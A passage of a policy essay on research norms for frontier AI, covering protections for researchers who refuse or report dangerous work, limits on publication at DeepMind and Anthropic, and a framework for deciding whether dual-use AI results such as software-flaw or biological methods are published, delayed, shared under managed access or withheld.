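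If she meets these conditions, she can take her evidence to the attorney general, and the lab may not punish her for it. In court, she would have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The lab would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This protection is much stronger than anything in the Recommendation, but it does not cover a newspaper interview.

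It also does not cover her refusal. Another section of California's labour code protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but building a security tool is usually legal. The lab could accept her report, keep her on the project and dismiss her if she refused to work on it.

### Objections from employers and governments

Employers will object that reports expose trade secrets, which is a good reason to limit who receives the reports but not to do without them. A 2016 US statute already gives people immunity under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A text for AI could extend this immunity to reports of serious dangers that are not yet illegal. The engineer in the example could also report weak security without disclosing model weights or training methods.

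Classified work is harder to write rules for, because a government cannot let each engineer decide which secrets to release. The EU directive does not affect national rules on classified information. But withdrawing from the work discloses nothing, so secrecy is no reason to deny the right to withdraw. For reporting, a state could name an inspector with the necessary security clearance. This would probably work less well than an ordinary regulator, since the inspector belongs to the government that ordered the work. If a state will not accept such an inspector, it should declare the exception openly and keep it narrow. Donders and Tararas note that the 1974 text already set this condition for departures.

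A report can also spread the hazard it describes. Someone who publishes a working attack to prove that an AI model can produce one also gives it to any criminal who reads it. The EU directive reasonably makes public disclosure the exception, protecting people who go public mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time or when the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. A text on AI norms could add that public warnings should omit technical details that would help an attacker. A duty to report is also easier to defend if it requires telling a competent recipient rather than everyone.

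A lab will often replace a researcher who refuses to work on a project, and the replacement may now be an AI agent, since OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks without help. I would expect managers to argue in private that refusal therefore changes nothing. Refusal can still cause delay, particularly when few people have the skill or when several refuse together, and it spares the researcher from doing something she thinks is wrong. But it is a weak safety measure if the project continues, so her written objection should start a review that goes on after she has left.

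Some institutions have gone further and refuse certain work as a matter of policy. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) advocates civil clauses, under which a university or civilian institute declines all military research. It argues that scientists and institutions share responsibility for how others apply their results, even when they take part only indirectly. A civil clause prevents the institution from giving work that one researcher refuses to another, though the funder can go elsewhere. It would not suit most AI companies, whose general-purpose models have both civilian and military customers. A narrower version might, such as a published list of uses the company will not build for.

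### Elements of a usable clause

A clause for AI researchers should keep the immediate right to withdraw from the 2017 text and borrow most of the machinery from whistleblower law. It needs at least these elements:

1. **People.** The clause covers anyone who does or supervises the work, including contractors and students, and protects former staff who report.
2. **Grounds for withdrawing.** An honest belief that the project's purpose or foreseeable use is seriously harmful is enough. An annex gives examples, such as autonomous cyberattack, in place of the bare words "dual use".
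3. **Notice.** The researcher states her objection in writing and makes a safe handover, so that nobody abandons a running experiment or a group of active agents. She does not have to convince her manager.
4. **Pay and status.** The employer offers equivalent work. If it has none, she gets a fixed period on full pay, during which her shares continue to vest and her visa sponsorship continues where the law allows. The WFSW declaration proposed something similar for redundancy in 1969, with paid time to move to another job or compensation on a scale set in advance.
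5. **A limited duty to report.** It applies when a researcher has reasonable grounds to suspect serious danger and a protected channel is open to her. It does not depend on anyone having broken the law.
6. **Named recipients.** An internal office comes first, but she can go directly to an outside authority if she distrusts it. Classified projects have a cleared inspector. Going public is protected if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.
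7. **An answer.** The recipient replies by a deadline, and the board sees the objection even if the researcher has withdrawn or resigned.
8. **Protection that she cannot sign away.** Retaliation includes demotion, bad references and the loss of earned shares. Once she shows that her report or refusal played a part, the employer has to prove that it had another reason, and no exit agreement can waive these rights.

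## Writing the rule on openness and on limits to publication

The 2017 Recommendation treats publication as the normal outcome of research. In the preamble, UNESCO calls open communication of results "the strongest guarantee of accuracy and objectivity", and most of the provisions on openness follow from this. Researchers should promote access to their results and share data with each other, policy-makers and, wherever possible, the public (paragraph 16(a)(v)). Governments should set up mechanisms for open science (paragraph 21), encourage publication of results along with the data, methods and software behind them (paragraph 35), and encourage open access, which lets anyone read research without paying (paragraph 36). They should also make peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before it appears, a norm for all scientific publishing (paragraph 26).

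It is hard to say how much of a frontier AI lab's work this default covers. A trained model is arguably a result of research, and anyone who wants to run it needs its weights, the numbers that training produces. If weights count as results or software, governments should be encouraging labs to publish their main product, which nobody can take back once others have copied it. UNESCO probably did not have this in mind in 2017. A similar text on AI would need to list separately each thing that people should share, since the case for publishing safety test results is much stronger than the case for publishing weights or the details of training methods.

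The exceptions to the default concern other people's rights, and none of them covers a result that is dangerous to publish. Researchers should be "mindful of existing rights" when they share, and under paragraph 18(d) governments should balance open access against intellectual property. Under paragraph 37, results should have legal protection, particularly through patents and copyright. A patent at least makes a description of the invention public. The Recommendation does not mention trade secrets, which AI companies rely on heavily and which protect an idea only while it stays hidden.

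Peer review does not fill that gap, because reviewers mainly judge whether a result is right. Companies can also ignore peer review more easily than any other part of the default. They announce many findings on their own websites, and paragraph 26 is not among the paragraphs that governments should urge all employers to follow.

### The tests in paragraph 38

Paragraph 38 applies when someone restricts a researcher's right to publish or communicate results. Governments should then ensure that:

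1. the restriction is "strictly minimized"
2. it is consistent with the public interest
3. it is consistent with the rights of the employer and of fellow workers
4. researchers still get credit for their contributions
5. the terms of employment state it in writing, as clearly as possible
6. researchers can find out whether it applies to a particular case, and how to appeal

This works well against a familiar abuse, in which a researcher finishes a paper and only then learns that a sponsor can block it. But most of the tests are about how an employer restricts publication, and they give little help in deciding whether it should. A lab that published working instructions for a cyberattack would fully satisfy paragraph 38, because it had restricted nothing. UNESCO did not address the separate problem of how to weigh a single dangerous result.

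Paragraph 38 also does not separate withholding for safety from withholding for profit. A company that hides a training method faces the same six tests whether it is worried about rivals copying the method or criminals using it, and it need not give its reason. But the reason affects how long withholding is justified and who should still be told. A commercial reason usually weakens as competitors find the same method for themselves, and it is a poor reason to keep anything from a regulator. Safety can justify withholding for as long as there is no defence, but it is also a good reason to tell the people who could build one.

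Another weakness is that only the researcher has the right to appeal. That makes sense if researchers want to publish and employers want to stop them. At an AI company, though, many researchers own shares whose value depends partly on keeping secrets. If they and their employer agree on secrecy, nobody with a right under paragraph 38 has a motive to use it.

### The grounds in the 2021 Recommendation on Open Science

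UNESCO (2021) went on to adopt a separate Recommendation on Open Science, on 23 November of that year. It goes further than paragraph 38 by naming acceptable grounds for secrecy. In the final text that went to the General Conference, UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on Open Science* (2021), paragraph 8 provides that access should be as open as possible and that restrictions must be proportionate and justified. They are justifiable only on the listed grounds:

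- human rights, privacy, personal information and respect for human subjects
- national security, legal process and public order
- confidentiality and intellectual property
- sacred and secret indigenous knowledge
- rare, threatened or endangered species

UNESCO's list of grounds for restricting openness includes the protection of rare species but not the danger that someone will misuse a result. A lab that wanted to withhold a method for finding software flaws would have to argue from national security, public order or the human rights of possible victims, while a lab that wanted to protect its lead over competitors could simply cite intellectual property. Confidentiality is an even broader ground, since UNESCO does not specify whose confidentiality it means or what makes information confidential. The closest thing to a general safety limit is in the definition of open hardware, which lets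 people circulate designs and code if this complies with national law on safe use.

Two other parts of paragraph 8 would be useful for AI. The first is that people who cannot publish data or code may still share it with specific users under defined criteria, which is a form of managed access. UNESCO leaves the criteria to local, national or regional governing bodies, so a company would not be free to pick its own readers. The second is that the need for a restriction may grow or shrink over time, but paragraph 8 sets no deadline for reviewing restrictions.

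The 2021 text is weaker on companies. Under it, open science principles "should also guide" privately funded research, but the provision on openly licensing results covers only publicly funded work. It mainly recommends that governments start a discussion about how far the principles might extend to the private sector.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its staff to publish. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for multiple approvals. The embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One DeepMind researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting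 out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, a model design, in 2017, and most large language models since then have used it, including those of Google's competitors.

Taken alone, the embargo does fairly well under paragraph 38. It has an end date, it covers only some papers, and an employer has a real interest in protecting what it paid for. But six months is a long time in a field where OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks between March and October 2026. A paper delayed that long may be of little use to competitors, which is presumably what the employer intends, but its authors may also get little credit if another group has published first.

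Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If that is right, the practice fails the public-interest test. Readers who see only the favourable comparisons get a false picture of the field, and people who rely on a flawed model have an interest in the flaw becoming known.

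Outsiders cannot see the employment contracts, so they cannot tell whether the tests on written terms and appeals are met. Researchers must convince several colleagues to get permission, but it is unclear whether one who fails can appeal. The British government could ask about both the terms and the appeals, since the United Kingdom is a Member State and paragraph 38 is one of the provisions it should urge on every employer of researchers.

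Google may also have lost staff because of its secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, based on figures from Zeki, which tracks where AI specialists work. Zeki's researchers suggest that the tighter rules weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The evidence for this is mostly that the departures and the rule change came at about the same time, and Anthropic, the most popular destination, also keeps many things secret.

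### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic's best-documented restriction applied to another organization's research. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave internal data and staff interviews to METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

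Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic left the main conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors develop AI faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

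The missing evidence matters because its meaning was unclear. METR found several plausible interpretations for much of it, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers trying to judge which side is right about the threshold cannot see all the evidence METR saw.

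In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She refused because the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

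Not wanting to speed up other developers could be a safety ground for secrecy or a commercial one. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast has a sincere reason not to help other labs advance faster. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead just before it sells shares to the public. Paragraph 38 provides no way to tell these motives apart, and the company itself may not be able to.

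A parliamentary committee does not train models, so reading the evidence the company refuses to share would not make it a faster competitor. The chair, Byrne (2026), made roughly this point on the same day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The remaining reason to refuse is that the committee might leak the material. That worry is reasonable, but the two sides could negotiate how to keep the material safe.

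Anthropic has already separated safety from commercial grounds for withholding information. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gave two reasons for not making all its safety information public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The company had also labelled individual redactions in a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found five redacted passages, four labelled as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR read all five and mostly agreed with the labels, though one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It concluded that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little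 to improve public understanding of the risk, although some information in one passage could have been published with little downside.

A company can give its reasons for redacting each passage, and an outsider can check them. This was easier in the METR case because the redactions had little effect on METR's conclusions.

| Test in paragraph 38 | Google DeepMind's reported rules | Anthropic's redactions |
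| --- | --- | --- |
| Strictly minimised | plausible for the embargo; doubtful for unflattering results | unknown; the right to redact covered everything non-public |
| Public interest | fails for unflattering results, if the reports are right | disputed between the company and the committee |
| Employer's rights | meets | METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, but it has a legitimate interest in its secrets |
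| Credit | at risk if others publish first | meets; METR published under its own name |
| Written terms | unknown | METR disclosed the redaction right, but the test assumes an employment contract |
| Appeal | unknown | unknown; METR could at least tell readers what the redactions affected |

### Openness against caution

The first argument for openness is that it makes research more accurate. Other specialists can find mistakes that a lab's own staff have missed or would rather not look for, but only if they see the methods and data. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, applies this argument to AI safety. She thinks it is too early to talk mainly of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" what companies say, because the study of how humans might lose control of AI is so young. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies do not usually make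 claims precise enough to verify. If she is right, a trusted auditor who reads everything in private and reports a verdict is a poor substitute for publication, since researchers need to argue about the evidence before they can agree on what an auditor should look for.

Openness also helps people outside the leading labs. In April 2025 the head of the European startup Iris.ai warned that DeepMind's new rules would stifle innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). She has an obvious interest, because companies like hers build on what bigger ones publish. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* similarly describes companies withholding research they might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas that helped the field grow. The loss is probably greatest in poorer countries,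 which have few frontier labs and few people who could join one. The 2021 text lists fairness between researchers in developed and developing countries among its core values, and paragraph 18(b) of the 2017 Recommendation presents equal access to science as a social and ethical requirement.

The argument for caution is that a lab can publish a withheld method later, but it cannot withdraw one that thousands of people have downloaded. This matters even if nobody is malicious. If one lab publishes a technique that makes training much cheaper, all its competitors get faster at once, including those with the weakest safeguards. Publication does not clearly benefit poorer countries, because their hospitals can have old computer systems and no security staff, which makes them easy targets for anyone who misuses the result.

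Publishing research later does not always undo the effects of keeping it secret. If a parliament must decide this winter whether to regulate AI that improves itself, and the best evidence on how fast that is happening comes out in two years, the evidence will come too late to inform the decision. Secrecy also leaves the company that profits from it to judge the danger.

Much of the disagreement goes away when we consider what the lab is withholding. The argument for openness is strongest for evidence about what models can do and how risky they are, while instructions that would let someone build or misuse them give the strongest grounds for caution. The METR case is difficult because detailed evidence that a lab is getting faster may well reveal how it got faster.

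### A revised paragraph 38

A version for AI could keep the six tests and also require a named ground, a time limit and an independent reader. It might read as follows.

> 38. Where anyone restricts the publication of research on frontier AI, Member States should ensure that the restriction is consistent with the public interest and with the rights of employers and fellow workers, that researchers receive credit for their contributions, and that the party imposing the restriction:
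>
> (a) states in writing each ground for it (danger to people, national security, the privacy or other rights of third parties, or commercial interest) and the material each ground covers;
>
> (b) withholds no more than those grounds require, and publishes a general description of what is missing;
>
> (c) sets an end date. A commercial restriction on findings about the capabilities, risks or pace of improvement of AI models ends within six months. A restriction on any other ground lasts up to one year, after which the independent reader described in (d) decides whether to renew it;
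>
> (d) shows the full material to an independent reader if the material bears on a serious danger or the restriction lasts longer than six months. The reader has no financial stake in the developer, and publishes an opinion on whether the stated grounds are accurate, whether the restriction is as narrow as it could be, and whether the missing material would change the conclusions;
>
> (e) does not use commercial interest as a reason to withhold evidence of serious danger from a public authority that needs it and can keep it confidential;
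>
> (f) states clearly in the terms of employment, or in writing before work begins if there are none, which restrictions may apply, tells researchers how to find out whether one covers a particular case, and allows them to appeal to the independent reader.

The reader's questions in (d) come largely from the criteria that METR used for the sabotage report. The six-month limit in (c) comes from DeepMind. The limit covers findings about models but not commercial secrets about how to build them, for which each company would set its own date. A text that required companies to publish their training methods after six months would have no chance of being accepted, and it would also spread the knowledge that the cautious side worries about most.

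Under this draft, DeepMind could keep its embargo but would have to label it commercial. It would have to publish any unflattering comparison between Google's models and a competitor's within six months. Anthropic would have to decide whether each redaction in METR's assessment protected the public or its own market position, and it could claim both. If it claimed only market position, any redacted finding about the pace of improvement would become public by May 2027, though a training method in the same passage could stay hidden.

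Finding the reader would be the hard part. METR spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's data, and few of the people who can do such work are neither employees nor shareholders of an AI company. METR has neither tie, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next assessment and would be in an awkward position ruling on redactions to its own report. A government body might do better. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, could read the missing evidence and advise the Commons committee. If Anthropic feared a leak, the institute's staff could read the material at the company's offices and take no copies.

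## Deciding whether a dual-use AI result should be published

Paragraph 38 of the 2017 Recommendation contains no method for deciding whether a particular result is too dangerous to publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) fills much of this gap with a model that compares how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a result with how much it helps people who want to stop them. The model leaves out every other benefit of publishing, including economic growth and scientific progress, so a result can help misuse more than prevention and still be worth publishing.

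### Why a software flaw and a biological method need different answers

Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would soon have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from each other. They also gain little if they cannot use it, for instance because they have no laboratory. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a level of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

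Defenders have to understand the result too, but they also need a working fix and a way to get it to everyone at risk. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks and distribute the patch over the internet. Locksmiths had a harder time in 2003, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building.

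The example below uses invented numbers. In both cases, 100 groups want to do harm, and one unit of harm is the amount a capable group does when nobody has a defence.

| | Software flaw | Biological design method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups able to use the result | 80 | 10 |
| Groups that would get it without publication | 48 (60% of 80) | 1 (10% of 10) |
| Share of harm that a fix prevents | 75% | 10% |
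| Harm if nobody publishes | 48 | 1 |
| Harm if somebody publishes | 80 × 0.25 = 20 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |

Publishing the flaw reduces harm from 48 units to 20. Publishing the biological method raises harm from 1 unit to 9, even though far fewer groups can use the method, and in biology one unit of harm could be an epidemic.

Publication reduces harm if the share of capable attackers who would have had the result anyway, plus the share of harm that the fix prevents, is more than 1. The sum is 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 for the flaw and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the biological method. The number of attackers and the damage each can do affect how much harm is at stake, but not whether publication reduces it.

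The rule assumes that nobody builds a fix unless somebody publishes. If defenders could install the patch without attackers noticing, harm from the flaw would fall to 12 units (48 × 0.25), less than with publication. The rule also does not account for the delay in patching. On the day of publication, before anyone has installed a patch, all 80 groups can attack undefended systems. Both are reasons to tell defenders before publishing.

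Shevlane and Dafoe argue against counting other researchers in the first share. If a rival lab is going to publish the same method next month, attackers will have it anyway, and counting that lab would put the share close to 1. Every lab could use this reasoning to excuse itself, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concludes that publishing AI research would help misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Much misuse of AI exploits social habits, which are hard to change. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop treating a familiar voice as proof of identity. The paper predates AI models that can find serious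 software flaws themselves. Today a lab's results might include both a list of flaws and the method that found them. The lab could reasonably publish the list once the flaws are patched but withhold the method, which no single patch can counter.

### Full publication and delay

A lab's options, from least to most restrictive, are full publication, delay, staged release, coordinated disclosure, managed access and withholding. Full publication lets anyone read the paper and download anything released with it. It is right for most research, including any result where the two shares add up to well over 1.

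The weakness of publication is that nobody can undo it, and safeguards built into a model offer only limited protection. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of risks and controls, further training can remove the safeguards from a model with public weights. Models trained on biological data often have no safeguards to remove because they cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so controls on them have to come mostly from outside the model.

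Researchers often publish in full without visibly weighing the danger. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers that introduced AI agents for attacking computer systems. Of these, 57% acknowledged dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete step to reduce the danger. The teams released code in 39% of cases and printed attack prompts in another 11%. Only 7% said they had withheld the code or limited access to it for security reasons. Nearly all the teams protected their own experiments with sandboxes and human confirmation, so they considered harm, but mostly to their own labs and targets.

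Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, of which 58% come with open code for running them and 3.2% have a documented safeguard. Many of these models design drugs or ordinary proteins, and most of those probably need no safeguard. It is more worrying that only 2.5% of all the models have a documented risk assessment, because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone considered if the rest needed safeguards.

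Delaying publication keeps a result from everyone until a set date. This helps if someone is already working on a defence and will finish before attackers find the result themselves. If nobody outside the lab knows about the danger, the people who could prepare for it usually don't, and the delay mainly protects the lab's lead over its competitors.

### Staged release and GPT-2

In a staged release, a lab publishes a model in steps, usually from the weakest version to the strongest, and watches for misuse in between. OpenAI made the practice famous in February 2019 with its language model GPT-2. It published a small version and held back the largest because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

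Two master's students at Brown University had meanwhile built and published their own version, to show that a malicious actor could do the same. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. He later argued that they were, so researchers needed access to build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe trace this argument to computer security, where it often works because knowing about a flaw helps people patch it. They doubt that it applies to fake text. A University of Washington team built Grover, which generated fake news and could also help detect it. When the team filtered out the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them.

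The GPT-2 case doesn't settle whether staged release works. Little misuse came to light, which could mean that the caution worked or that there was never much danger. The students' copy shows that staging cannot keep a model from skilled people for long, but OpenAI could still use the months between releases to watch what people did with the smaller versions.

Releasing a frontier model in stages makes sense if misuse of the weaker version is a fair guide to misuse of the stronger one. That is doubtful when a capability appears only in the largest model. The lab should also decide in advance what evidence would stop the next stage, because staging only delays the release if no evidence could stop it.

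### Coordinated disclosure and the PHP leak

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a danger tells the people who can fix it, and the public learns of it later, ideally when the fix is ready. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that such a head start works. Defenders have to finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the publication date. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

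μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The relative speed of defenders and attackers matters much more than the length of the embargo. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers three months (λ = 4). A one-year embargo then succeeds about 11% of the time, and even an endless one would succeed only one time in nine. If defenders instead needed a month and attackers a year, a three-month embargo would succeed about 89% of the time.

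The formula leaves out leaks, which were the main problem with PHP in October 2026. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 11 August the security firm Calif reported a flaw that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) credits the discovery to an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models the company otherwise restricts.

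The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes a disclosure that went well until two days before the planned release. On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that Calif also posted a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies spread even after Calif deleted the original.

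The PHP team had partly prepared for a leak by reserving the right to release the fix early if details became public, according to a notice quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026). It brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but could not publish immediately because it was still packaging the fix. According to the foundation, the software distributor Chainguard then published the fix before everyone else. Attackers could study it to work out the flaw while other users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's requests for comment.

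The embargo had to include distributors so that the fix would reach users sooner, but each extra recipient made a leak more likely. The ten weeks of secrecy probably helped despite the leak. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

Getting the fix to everyone is a bigger problem. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be fixed. If a fix prevents only half the harm, publication reduces harm only if more than half of the capable attackers would have found the flaw anyway. That is plausible here, since two teams reported the flaw on the same day. The team that released the patch also had little choice about publishing, because a patch for open-source software reveals the flaw.

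Another serious flaw became public two days after the October release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), and users waited almost four weeks for the fix. The November update also repaired an incomplete fix from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). An embargo on one flaw draws attention to the code around it, so the people fixing it should expect to need a second round of fixes.

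### Managed access and the DNA-screening paper

Managed access gives sensitive data, code or models only to vetted people, under set conditions. A recent test involved companies that make DNA to order, which use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Researchers found in computer studies that AI design tools could rework proteins of concern so that the software missed them. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, describes his team's response in the company's *When AI Meets Biology*.

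The team started in late 2023 and spent ten months working confidentially with partners on tests and patches. It published in *Science* in October 2025, once the patches were in wide use. The paper left out some data and code, which researchers can request from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. The material is tiered by hazard, and approved users sign agreements before they receive any. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the system running, and the system has rules for declassifying material when the risk subsides.

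This is close to a model case, but it was easier to handle because the fix was a software patch that only a limited number of companies had to install. The invented biological method in the table scored badly because hardly any defence existed, whereas this finding came with one, so the field a result belongs to is a poor guide. Horvitz also does not report how many researchers have applied or how many the committee has refused, which outsiders would need to know to judge whether the system is fair.

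Others want managed access to start earlier, with the data that models learn from. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest level, which contains the vast majority of the data, would have no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, researchers would bring their code to a secure computer and take away only checked results. The evidence that restricting data would work is only suggestive. Two biological models did worse on virus tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training, and one improved when researchers put some back. But some models predict how viruses will fare from genetic sequences alone, so restricting only the richer experimental data might not achieve much. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major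 outbreak, because slow access could lead to deaths.

Managed access to AI models in biology is still mostly a proposal. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a January report, written for the biosecurity programme NTI|bio, that proposes tying access to each tool's level of risk. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, recommends giving verified scientists more access than the public, but adds that nobody has systematically deployed a way to verify them for AI biosecurity. Most schemes rely on an employer or university to vouch for the user, which is convenient but shuts out independent researchers and does little about malicious insiders.

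### Withholding and the bird flu papers

Withholding a result means keeping back all or part of it with no publication date. The best-known attempt involved two papers on H5N1 bird flu, submitted in 2011 by teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin. Both described altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

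Nobody found a workable way to give those details only to the health officials and researchers who needed them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the advisory board approved revised versions of both papers, one of them by 12 votes to 6, and both had appeared in full by the end of June. The board had been asked too late, when the work was complete and one team had already presented its results at a conference.

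US policy then moved the decision to an earlier stage of research. From 2012, federal agencies had to review research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, and a 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions their own duties. In 2017 the health department began reviewing, before funding, work likely to create pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A single policy was due to replace these rules on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the new policy. Institutions therefore had to adopt a policy that was already due to be revised or replaced. All these rules worked mainly through federal research funding, which frontier AI companies mostly do not rely on.

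AI researchers can publish a result while withholding part of the method. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) leaves out some operational details. The researchers told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing, and they plan to release their test environment. Other researchers can then study the danger without getting a ready-to-use worm, though a skilled attacker may be able to fill in the missing details.

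### A procedure for AI results

A text on AI research norms could ask labs to do the following.

1. Before a project starts, the lab asks whether success would give outsiders a new way to do serious harm. If it might, the lab names a reviewer who understands that kind of harm and has no stake in the publication.
2. When results arrive, the lab separates the findings, code, data, model weights and training method, and decides on each of them individually.
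3. For each part, the reviewer estimates what share of capable attackers would have it anyway and how much harm a fix would prevent. The estimates are ranges, and other labs' plans to publish do not count.
4. The lab tells those who can build or install a fix, agrees a date with them and prepares for a leak.
5. It chooses the least restrictive option that the estimates support. If they point both ways, it starts with the more cautious option, because it can still publish later.
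6. It records its reasons, publishes a general description of anything it holds back, and reviews the decision on a fixed date.

The second step matters because different parts of a result help different people. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a scientific insight is most useful to highly skilled groups, code to less skilled ones, and weights to those who cannot afford to train a model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly separates disclosure into four levels, so that researchers can show the evidence for a claim without releasing a dangerous capability. The record in the last step resembles a recommendation in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) to keep track of papers that reviewers reject as too risky.

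Suppose a lab finds a training method that doubles the number of serious flaws its model can find in common software. The lab should publish that result soon, because governments and software maintainers need to know what they face. It should report the individual flaws to the maintainers through coordinated disclosure and give maintainers of important software managed access to the model, as OpenAI did for PHP's maintainers. It should withhold the training method, and review that decision after perhaps six months, because few criminals could discover the method on their own and no patch would protect everyone from every model trained with it.

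### Objections to reviewing results

Some researchers doubt that reviewers can foresee misuse at all, and the PHP case supports them. A developer found the first signs of the main flaw in 2024, during work that followed a security audit. The team suspected an attack was possible but found no way to carry it out, and other problems took priority. If people who know the code that well can misjudge a flaw for two years, a reviewer at an AI lab will sometimes misjudge a result too. But the procedure doesn't require anyone to predict a particular attack, and it is usually easier to judge whether a fix exists and how fast it could spread. A fixed date for a second review also helps. The PHP team had none, and by the foundation's own account, work on a fix stalled and restarted for months because the team decided by consensus and could not agree.

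Fast rediscovery is a stronger objection. If Calif and OpenAI could report the same problem on the same day, a criminal group with a good model might have been days behind. This is a good argument for short embargoes on single software flaws, but a weaker one for methods that need a lot of computing power or rare expertise. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging by the most capable attackers alone, since a state agency may already have a method that many less capable groups lack.

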